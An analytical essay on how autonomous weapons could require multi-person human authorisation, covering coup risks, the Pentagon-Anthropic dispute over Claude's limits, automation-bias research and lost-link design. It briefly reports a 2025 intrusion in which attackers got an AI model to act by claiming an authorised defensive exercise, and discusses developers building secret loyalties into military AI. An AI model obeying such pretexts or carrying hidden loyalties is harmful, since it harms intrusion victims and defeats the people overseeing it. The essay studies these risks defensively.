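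Forethought describes four routes to a military coup, and a quorum addresses only one of them, a command structure that gives one person too much control. The other three are secret loyalties that a developer builds into the software, hacking, and a hidden programme to build a private robot army. An enforcement layer from an independent supplier might still block fire if the targeting software were disloyal, but the builders of a private army would leave it out. Forethought therefore also recommends several independent suppliers of military AI and a remote off-switch that does not rely on the weapon's AI.

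Robots can surround a parliament without firing, so even a perfect lock on their warheads would not rule out a coup. To guard against one, the authorisation order would have to cover where armed robots may go as well as what they may attack.

### Presidents, appointees and emergencies

Giving outsiders a say over military orders may conflict with a country's constitution. The US Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, and in practice the president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. A president could argue that a law letting a judge or legislator block an attack takes away part of the president's authority as commander-in-chief. Supporters of the law could reply that the Constitution also lets Congress make rules for the armed forces.

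A delegate from Congress would face a further obstacle, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress could not put an official whom it had the power to remove in charge of carrying out a law. Congress currently has a much weaker role. Under laws described in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing its policy on autonomous weapons. It must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

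A legislature can hold a real key, as in Germany, where parliament must approve armed deployments abroad. If the danger is imminent, the government may act first, but it must then seek approval without delay and end the deployment if parliament refuses. Parliament approves the mission and leaves individual attacks to commanders.

A multi-signature scheme could divide the work in the same way. A legislature's delegate might sign a 30-day permission to use the drones in one theatre of war, and the brigade's signatories would sign each day's orders under that permission. The drones would reject any order for a place outside the theatre. The signatories could then order the attack on the enemy brigade without waiting for the legislature, but they would need the legislature's key to turn the drones on the country's own capital.

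Separate keys give little protection if one leader chooses everyone who holds them. In South Korea, the defence minister who proposed martial law was a civilian appointed by President Yoon. In February 2025, according to press reports, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want lawyers to be roadblocks to the commander-in-chief's orders. Different institutions could appoint the signatories for fixed terms. Any change to the list of keys could also require the existing quorum's approval, so that a leader could not replace three people one day and have a valid quorum the next. These safeguards would help little if the leader's party controlled all the appointing institutions.

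In an emergency, a requirement for consent can leave a country undefended if signatories are asleep, dead or unable to agree. Spare signatories reduce that risk, and signatories could approve defence against incoming missiles in advance. A general exception for emergencies is more dangerous, because people who seize power often claim there is an emergency. Forethought expects scrutiny to be weakest in a crisis. An exception would be harder to abuse if it depended on something the weapon can measure, such as an approaching missile, rather than on a leader's declaration. Approval afterwards works less well for attacks than for troop deployments, because a parliament can bring soldiers home but cannot reverse a strike.

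### Whether a weapon should refuse orders

Another way to replace the soldier's refusal is to train autonomous weapons to obey the law and refuse orders to break it, which Forethought thinks developers should do. Military AI systems in 2025 followed instructions and left their operators to judge whether those instructions were legal. To prevent a coup, a weapon would sometimes have to refuse an order even when a general insisted it was lawful.

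A weapon built to carry out every order will also carry out a usurper's. If its software can reject orders it classes as improper, it may misread the situation and reject a proper one. An enemy who understood the software could cause such errors deliberately, perhaps by parking ambulances among their tanks. A wrongly rejected order might let a few tanks escape in the attack on the enemy brigade, but in air defence it might let a missile hit a city. If a president and a parliament each accused the other of breaking the law, the software would in effect determine which of them was the lawful government.

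Someone must also decide how the weapon should interpret an unclear law. Forethought considers three approaches and finds a danger in each:

- If the weapon follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, the writer gains a power that nobody else can see in the text.
- If it defers to a committee, the committee could use it to stage a coup.
- If it interprets the text independently, it may act on a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

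Forethought most strongly recommends testing weapons and their rules against a very wide range of strange cases before deployment. Such testing would expose many errors, but it would not settle who the lawful government is during a constitutional crisis.

Simple, mechanical refusals, such as the enforcement layer's checks on signatures and area, avoid much of the difficulty because they do not require the drone to judge whether an attack is lawful. Forethought's more speculative proposal, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a state's own citizens, could work partly this way. A drone can detect whether it is inside the national border, though it cannot reliably distinguish a citizen from an invader.

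When a weapon follows mechanical rules, the signatories make the legal judgement from a file before launch. A soldier sent to clear a square can see that the crowd is unarmed and decide not to shoot. A drone could come closer to this if it paused and asked a person whenever the scene differed from the file, but it would still need a radio link.

### A supplier's limits as an outside veto

The company that supplies a weapon's software could also restrain its use by forbidding certain applications in its contracts. Forethought favours such terms, partly because a government cannot rewrite them alone. It also wants contracts to let either side veto especially dangerous deployments. In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tested this kind of restraint.

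US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon, and gave them three days to agree.

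Anthropic's chief executive replied in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. But he considered current AI too unreliable to control them, and argued that without proper oversight they could not be trusted to exercise the judgement that professional troops show every day. The second objection resembles Forethought's concern about losing soldiers who can refuse.

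Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reported that the Pentagon's spokesman said it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Its dispute with Anthropic was over who sets the limits. President Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the armed forces face operational uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This applies the unity-of-command objection to a company. Anthropic had tried to meet that objection by offering a contract clause, quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, stating that the licence gave it no right to "control or veto" lawful operational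 decisions.

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger national security, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two laws, which led to two court cases.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She found no evidence that the company would sabotage its model, and noted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, two to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent uses the Pentagon considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal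 Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law did not require a bad motive. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but does not ban it from the rest of the government.

Anthropic's restriction was a weak veto even before the blacklisting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that it was purely contractual, and that the company could neither enforce it technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model. It covered a category of use, so nobody at Anthropic would have reviewed a particular attack. A supplier that could switch weapons off remotely would have a real veto, but executives who hold no public office could then disable an army in wartime. Forethought considers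 executives of leading AI companies the people most likely to gain the secret loyalty of military systems, which is a good reason not to give one of them a key.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the September ruling, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). If the ruling stands, a supplier that insists on such a limit risks losing all its defence work, and the Pentagon can turn to a competitor that does not. A limit in legislation would bind the Pentagon and every supplier.

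## Whether several people check better than one

Signatories who are free to refuse can still miss a mistake. A quorum is worth the extra work only if the second and third people catch errors the first missed. Tests with flight crews and nurses have had mixed results. A second person sometimes catches an error, most plausibly by working through the evidence from the beginning, but people asked for a routine second signature rarely do that.

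### Crews and automated warnings

The most direct test concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, asked whether crews resist it better than individuals. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. In it, 144 students used a flight simulator, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. An automated aid announced these events and told them what to do. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

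The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average the students missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the screen. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure.

Two independent checks would have stopped many more mistakes. If each person followed a wrong instruction 54 per cent of the time, and either could stop the mistake, a pair would follow fewer than two of the six. The experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected a benefit of that size, though it could have missed a small one.

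However, the pairs were not a quorum, because only the pilot could press the buttons. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on while watching the instruments. A signatory whose approval is required might pay more attention. Professional pilots flying in pairs in a related NASA simulation also showed automation bias, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

Training helped more than working with someone else did. Students told beforehand about the typical errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average. Those told only that they must verify everything followed 3.31, and those told that they could verify followed 3.84. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, and nothing reduced the number of missed events.

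Removing the machine would not have solved the problem. In an earlier experiment with 80 students, Skitka found that students with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events, while students without one missed 0.18. But those with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 out of 100 against 84.

### Two signatures on a hospital ward

For decades, children's hospitals have required two nurses to check many medicines. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse passes on information that may influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and saying it contains five milligrams.

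Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to children. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. The nurses carried out 3,296 primed checks and only 36 independent ones. Where policy required a double-check, the odds of an error with one were 0.89 times the odds without one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

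Nurses could choose whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses. They double-checked 416, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses. They may have checked more carefully when they saw a reason to, or the nurses who asked for a second check may have been more careful anyway. An observational study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and 36 cases are too few to show whether independent checks work.

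*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's units, examined wards that required two signatures, a rule much like a quorum. It describes primed checking as a way to obtain those signatures and calls it "performative at best". One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. Signatories in a brigade renewing yesterday's authorisation order would be similarly tempted to skip the full check, even though different people might now be in the square.

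Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip or weaken these checks. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, having no colleague free and believing that the risk was low. They also note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's preparation. All of these problems are likely at a wartime headquarters.

Simulations give some support to a second check. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses identified more errors than one. NursingCenter (2019) summarises what appears to be the same trial and reports that two nurses were clearly better at spotting the wrong vial. Their advantage in spotting doses wrongly calculated from a patient's weight was not statistically significant.

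Pfeiffer (2020) distinguishes checking from critical thinking, and this distinction may explain the difference. Checking compares information from two sources, such as a prescription and a label, whereas finding a mistake in the prescription itself takes critical thinking. Signatories would likewise find it easier to notice that the coordinates in an order differ from those in the file than that a tank listed in the file is actually a tractor.

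*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that two checkers were better than one. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that the review mainly revealed a shortage of good studies, and it defended the selective use of independent checks. This reply is reasonable, but it supports careful checks on a few dangerous decisions rather than a second signature on everything.

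### Leaving it to the others

One cause of weak checking is diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less obliged to act when others could act instead. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62 per cent among students who believed one other person was listening, and to 31 per cent among those who believed four others were.

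If five real listeners had each had an independent 31 per cent chance of acting, the chance that at least one would help would have been about 84 per cent. The victim would have been no safer with five listeners than with one. This matters most for revocation, because any of the five signatories could call off the drones and each might assume that somebody else was doing so.

A consent rule makes it harder to do nothing, since three people must sign, but they can still leave the reading to each other. Skitka cites a study by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people in three-person groups made more than twice as many errors watching for brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. In the earlier quorum calculation, doubling each person's error rate was enough to make a 2-of-3 quorum slightly worse than one careful officer.

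Banks and public offices use a similar rule, the four-eyes principle, partly to prevent corruption, but it can increase it instead. In a laboratory bribery game that Jan Schikora reported in 2011, requiring two officials to decide together produced more corruption than leaving the decision to one. A game played for money is weak evidence about honest mistakes in war, but it is a reason to avoid choosing signatories who would all gain from the same wrong decision.

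### Machine advice about whom to attack

Signatories would often review targets that software had already proposed. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to such advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation, which they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was correct.

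People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The advice was sometimes right, so switching was not always a mistake. Many participants also had good reason to doubt themselves, because they had identified only about half of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds without a time limit.

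*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that future officers did better on the same task. In May 2025 the study tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and education. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier aircraft, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases and the public in 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for the cadets' greater skill in the practice rounds. Cadets also switched almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, which is a sensible response.

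Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include people who kept an answer that already matched the AI's. The lower rate of following wrong advice is more informative and suggests that training can help, although the study cannot show that training was the cause. Each cadet also decided alone, and the study does not show how often three cadets who saw the same wrong recommendation would all accept it.

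*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much less reassuring result. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

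In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from an initial average of 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent in those cases. In an online version with 423 people, the reversal rate was 67.3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong.

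The task made deference more likely than it would be at a headquarters, because participants could not look at the marked image again and never learned whether the robot had been right. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble military target identification. Agreement from the random robot also raised participants' confidence by about 16 points. A signatory who sees that two colleagues have signed might gain confidence in the same way, although the experiment did not test human colleagues.

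People may be warier of a machine's advice when the question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decision-making, participants who received a robot's ethical advice often questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong. People asked to authorise an attack may be less suspicious if the file presents it as a matter of recognising vehicles than if the file also describes the people nearby.

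### Patriot and Lavender

Combat differs from these experiments in ways that could make checking better or worse. Real signatories would know the weapons and the stakes, and could have far more than ten seconds. They would also be tired and frightened, and an enemy would be trying to deceive all of them at once. A few cases from real wars show what can happen, but none compares one approver with several.

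In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both airmen. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the radar, and no identification signal from the Tornado corrected the mistake. In April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and grew because established practice favoured the automated settings.

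The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which limited their access to the wider air picture. Another approver in the same cabin would have seen the same false symbol. Someone at a headquarters who could see the returning aircraft's route might have recognised the mistake, if the crew could have reached that person in time.

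People can also reject correct information from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew, in their account, rejected the combat system's correct identification of an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner. Advising signatories simply to distrust machines would therefore be dangerous too.

The best-known allegation of hasty approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024 +972 Magazine and Local Call published anonymous testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the testimony, the army knew from a sample that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong.

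The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to check independently whether each target met the legal and military criteria. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later Washington Post investigation, think the initial reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. The approval records are not public, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

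If the testimony is accurate, more signatures of the same kind would have changed very little. Three officers who each confirmed only that the target was a man would have approved every man the system had wrongly marked. Whether such approval counts as human control is a separate legal question.

### What would make the checks independent

**Separate evidence** would help most against errors that mislead everyone. Under the procedure sketched earlier, all five signatories read the same file, so an error in it could mislead them all. At least one signatory could examine the raw images, or evidence from another sensor, before seeing the software's conclusion. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before any AI advice appears. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that forced people to think analytically reduced overtrust, though the task was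 planning healthy meals.

**Hidden votes** prevent signatories from copying one another. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same obviously wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers privately. Military rank would probably add to the pressure to conform. But hiding the votes achieves little if the commander has already told the signatories what he wants.

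**Time to decide** matters, but signatories may not use it well. In the experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which combined time pressure with hidden features of the aircraft, so the result does not isolate the effect of time. The hospital double-checks that Westbrook and colleagues observed took 6.4 minutes on average, yet in nearly all of them the first checker had still primed the second. A minimum reading time would prevent signatories from approving within seconds, but it would not ensure that they thought about the evidence.

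Test cases with known answers would show whether the signatories were paying attention. Airports already insert false images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. Such tests are needed because people are bad at finding things they seldom see. In a 2005 experiment on simulated baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that observers missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. If nearly every order is sound, signatories may overlook the rare bad one for the same reason.

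Staff could test signatories by mixing deliberately flawed orders with real ones. The flawed orders would use keys that no weapon accepts, so approving one by mistake could not release a weapon. Staff could then measure how often each signatory was wrong and how often signatories were wrong together, both of which the quorum calculation had to assume. A force would have to limit the number of tests because each one takes time from real decisions.

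Requiring signatories to record their reasons might make them feel more accountable for their approval, but the evidence on accountability is mixed. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy can reduce automation bias in flight simulations. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots did not significantly change their performance, although pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Recording reasons could therefore become another formality, especially if signatories can reuse earlier text. Asking each signatory to name the weakest piece of evidence would be harder to fake, but this suggestion is untested.

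Explanations from the software are no substitute for these measures. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants used an aid that recommended steering left or right. They followed its wrong recommendations 60.6 per cent of the time when it showed more of its workings and 51.3 per cent of the time when it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

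## Making the weapon obey, including when it loses contact

Even careful signatories control a weapon only if it physically cannot fire without their approval. In the hypothetical attack by 20 drones, the enforcement layer imposes this requirement. The targeting software can send a request to arm the warhead, but the arming circuit stays open until the enforcement layer has checked the authorisation order and closes it. Shells and missiles already carry safe-and-arm devices, which keep the explosive from going off until the weapon has been through the acceleration of a launch. The enforcement layer would add human approval to such conditions.

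The enforcement layer can enforce only the limits it can measure. With its own clock, counter and position sensor, it can hold the drone to the time window, the number of engagements and the area. It cannot check the target class, because it relies on the targeting software to recognise an armoured vehicle. If that software misidentifies a tractor as a troop carrier inside the permitted area and time window, the enforcement layer will arm the warhead. Even with the warhead locked, a heavy drone can kill someone by falling on them at speed.

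### Oktenli's authority check

Burak Oktenli, who researches the control of AI-enabled systems, proposed a check of this kind in a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He argues that US policy requires human judgement over the use of force, but nothing in the machine ensures that anyone exercises it before the action is over. The machine may finish acting before its supervisor can react, steps that each look harmless may add up to serious harm, or an enemy may trick an AI model into bypassing its safeguards. He cites a cyberattack on roughly 30 organisations that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers got a model to carry out most of the intrusion by telling it that the work was part of an authorised defensive exercise.

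Oktenli would check for permission outside the AI model, at the point where the machine acts, and preferably in hardware the model does not control. Before a high-stakes action, the machine would wait a limited time for authorisation and abort if none arrived. Actions with higher stakes would need more human involvement. The check treats the AI as a black box, so an army could fit it to a system it bought and cannot fully inspect.

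An outside check works well against persuasion, because a story about a defensive exercise cannot make an invalid signature match the order. It works less well against harmless steps that add up to harm, because it judges each action separately. For example, twelve permitted attacks on vehicles could block the only road out of the town with wreckage just as its inhabitants are leaving. Limiting the number of engagements reduces the damage, but someone or something has to follow the whole mission to notice the pattern.

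Oktenli asks for authorisation by "a human", but his design doesn't rule out a quorum, because the check could as easily require three signatures as one.

### How long the weapon should wait

The length of the pause determines who can take part in it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to require a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover some time-critical defence. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment had longer than this, seven or ten seconds, to judge a single aircraft. In five seconds a person could stop an attack that looks obviously wrong, but would not have time to examine one that looks right.

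A minimum window also does not specify what happens if nobody answers. Under Oktenli's rule, the window has an upper limit and ends in an abort if nobody has answered by then.

A quorum could hardly form during such a pause. Under the earlier assumptions, three of five signatories need nearly three minutes, and a vehicle driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost two kilometres in that time. A more workable arrangement would have the quorum sign the order before launch and leave one supervisor to confirm each attack during the pause.

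Aborting is a bad default when a missile is about to hit a ship. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) would exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells from a treaty banning most autonomous weapons. Such a system would give a person as long to decide as safety allowed, then fire by itself. The exemption covers human-supervised defence of places or vehicles with people in them, and never attacks on people. The pause is the same as Oktenli's, but if nobody responds, the weapon fires instead of aborting. That default is defensible against a missile in flight, which has no passengers and leaves little doubt about its purpose, but it would be reckless for the drones over the farmland.

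### Authority that rises with the stakes

In the Modern War Institute article, a machine may reposition itself or collect more sensor data without human approval. A person must approve any strike near protected civilian infrastructure by a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles until it finds a target. The machine can act, hand the decision to a human, hold, or abort.

For the 20 drones, the order could let them scout anywhere in the square and attack armoured vehicles in open fields under the quorum's signatures. Within 500 metres of a house or the road, they would have to ask the supervisor. Somebody must decide beforehand what counts as high stakes. If the targeting software decides, then when it misreads the scene it will also misjudge how much supervision it needs. A map that people draw before launch avoids this problem, but it will not show later changes, such as a family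 taking shelter in a barn that morning.

Oktenli also wants authority to fall when the machine's sensors become less trustworthy. Oktenli, in *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a research proposal to DARPA, calculates it as

A = A_base × G(τ) × D(Δτ) × τ

where τ is a score from 0 to 1 for how far the sensors can be trusted, A_base is the starting authority, G is a gate that depends on the score and D damps the effect of sudden changes. If the gate and the damping are both 1 and the starting authority is 1, a trust score of 0.6 gives an authority of 0.6. The result places the machine on one of four levels. At the top it has full autonomy and full speed. Below that it is limited to half speed, then to quarter speed and a return home, and at the bottom its motors shut off. The machine regains a higher level only after trust has stayed high for some time, so that it does not flicker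 between levels.

Oktenli reports that this method took unsafe actions 3.4 per cent of the time in 350 simulation runs, against 42.3 per cent for a simple on-off threshold. He invented the method and holds provisional patents on it, and the figures are his own. They are also little help in judging the risk of wrong attacks. In the physical test he proposes, with a rover built from $484 of parts, an unsafe action means exceeding the speed or turning limit for the current level of authority. A controller with no intermediate levels is almost bound to do worse by that measure. The bottom level also doesn't suit every machine, because cutting the motors stops a rover but makes a drone fall.

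Jamming can degrade a drone's navigation and cut its radio link at the same time. The drone then can't reach a person just when a human decision is most needed, so it can only hold or abort.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had proposed a much more ambitious check in work for the US Army Research Office that ended in 2009. His *ethical governor* is a program that sits between a robot's decision software and its weapons. It holds a list of prohibitions, taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a list of obligations, taken from the mission. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. The governor then compares the available weapons and firing positions to find the least destructive way of hitting the target.

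One test scenario came from a 2006 news report about Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The fighters met the description of a target, so an obligation to attack applied, but a prohibition on attacks near cultural property also applied and took precedence.

The governor is meant to make the legal judgement that the enforcement layer leaves to people. It relies on the robot's own sensors, which Arkin assumed would eventually distinguish fighters from civilians well enough. A decoy that fools the sensors will also fool the governor. The enforcement layer has an easier task and would make fewer mistakes, but it would not block an attack on the cemetery unless somebody had marked it on the map.

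*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes how a second program, the responsibility advisor, takes an operator through a mission. When the operator logs in, the advisor checks their authorisation and date of training. The operator picks a mission that a commander has already cleared, then reads each obligation to use force and ticks it off. The advisor then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

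This procedure needs one approver at launch rather than a quorum. It could turn into the box-ticking that Westbrook and colleagues saw on hospital wards. The feasibility test did not address this risk, because a single experimenter posed as an inexperienced user and confirmed that the right warnings appeared.

### Whether an override needs two keys

Arkin's design does require two people for one act, making the robot fire when the governor has forbidden it. Both must give coded authorisation, and ideally they are the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The operator must first read why each prohibition applies and tick it off. The system then reports the override to legal counsel in the US military and to international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out the override, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

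One person can stop the robot without giving a reason. Arkin described this control to Communications of the ACM as "a big red button that says 'don't shoot' on it". Making it easier to stop the robot than to authorise force is sound, and matches the rule suggested earlier for revoking the drones' order. The choice of key-holders is weaker, because one is the other's subordinate.

The two-key rule adapts a safety precept for unmanned weapons, DSP-15, which belongs to the same set as the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007). The precept requires two independent, validated messages in the right order, neither of them from the weapon's own platform. One operator can satisfy it alone by sending a command to arm and then a command to fire. For overrides, Arkin and colleagues specify "two different authorized command entities". They also recommend that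 an operator who controls the robot directly make a "two-trigger" pull when the governor detects a violation, but the same person makes both pulls.

Their published logic contains a trap. The override works as a single switch that reverses whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor | Override switch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Can fire |
| Fire | Off | Can fire |
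| Fire | On | Cannot fire |

Suppose an operator turns the switch on to stop a permitted attack. The target then drives up to a mosque, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the switch is still on, it reverses that refusal, so one person's attempt to stop the robot allows it to fire. A separate stop signal that overrides every other input would avoid this, and the enforcement layer would need one too.

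Arkin's project also included an opinion survey, in which 59 per cent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical (Arkin 2009, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*). The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the figure cannot be generalised to the public as a whole.

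### Three ways to handle a lost link

All these checks are harder to run on a weapon that has lost its link. Hills, distance, a broken aerial or an enemy jammer can cut the connection, and a force may keep radio silence to hide. The US policy directive lists degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out.

Suppose 12 of the drones take off under the signed order, which is valid from 14:00 to 16:00. By 14:40, four have attacked. The enemy then switches on a jammer, and the other eight lose contact. Their designers could have prepared them for this in three ways.

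| Design | What the eight drones do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | Stop searching and fly back or land, with warheads locked | The enemy can end any attack with a jammer |
| Continue under the pre-signed order | Search the permitted area until 16:00, with one attack each | The situation changes and nobody can tell the drones |
| Choose new targets freely | Attack whatever the software rates most useful, such as a fuel lorry or the jammer | They attack things that nobody approved |

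Aborting follows most naturally from Oktenli's default, although his article does not discuss lost links by name. But a drone that lands in a field leaves a live warhead for a farmer or the enemy to find, and flying home requires a position fix, which jamming may prevent. If the drone is two seconds from a tank, swerving might do more harm than carrying on. The order should therefore specify where an aborting drone goes and when it is too late to turn away from a target that people have already approved.

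Continuing under the order keeps the human decision but does not update it after 14:40. Devitt's advance control directive is a long version of the same idea. A general argument for it comes from a US Army War College Press monograph (2026), which urges the Pentagon to define proper human judgement across the whole engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. Judgement before launch does count, and it may have been enough for CAPTOR in deep water, but conditions change faster in a square that contains a road and a town.

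Free choice gives the drones the most authority when people are least able to supervise them. Its one attraction is that an enemy may hesitate to jam the drones if he knows they will then choose their own targets. But this threat works only if the drones really are dangerous to everything around them. A jammer on the roof of the town's clinic would be an obvious target for the software, even though the order had excluded the town.

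The Department of Defense addressed part of this problem in its 2012 directive, which it reissued with changes in 2023. If communications with a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform degrade or fail, the weapon must not select and engage any target, or specific group of targets, that an authorised operator has not already selected. For example, it may finish attacking a tank that the operator chose, but it may not look for another.

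That rule does not cover the eight drones. "Armoured vehicles in the square" is not a specific group, so the directive would class the drones as autonomous. They would need to pass the senior review and stay within the directive's limits on time and place, or stop or ask an operator if they could not stay within them. The stricter rule on lost links therefore applies to the less autonomous weapons. A designer who wants a drone to keep searching for targets while jammed can seek approval for it as an autonomous weapon.

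### Why a revocation can fail

In the hypothetical attack, the enemy column surrenders at 14:55. A signatory immediately issues a validly signed revocation of the order, but none of the eight drones receives it. They still have permission to attack for another 65 minutes.

A drone whose communications are jammed cannot tell whether its order still stands or has been revoked. Stronger signatures would not help, because the drone receives no message to check. Its designers have to decide in advance what it does when no message arrives. Because a revocation is a veto, the attack continues unless the drone receives one.

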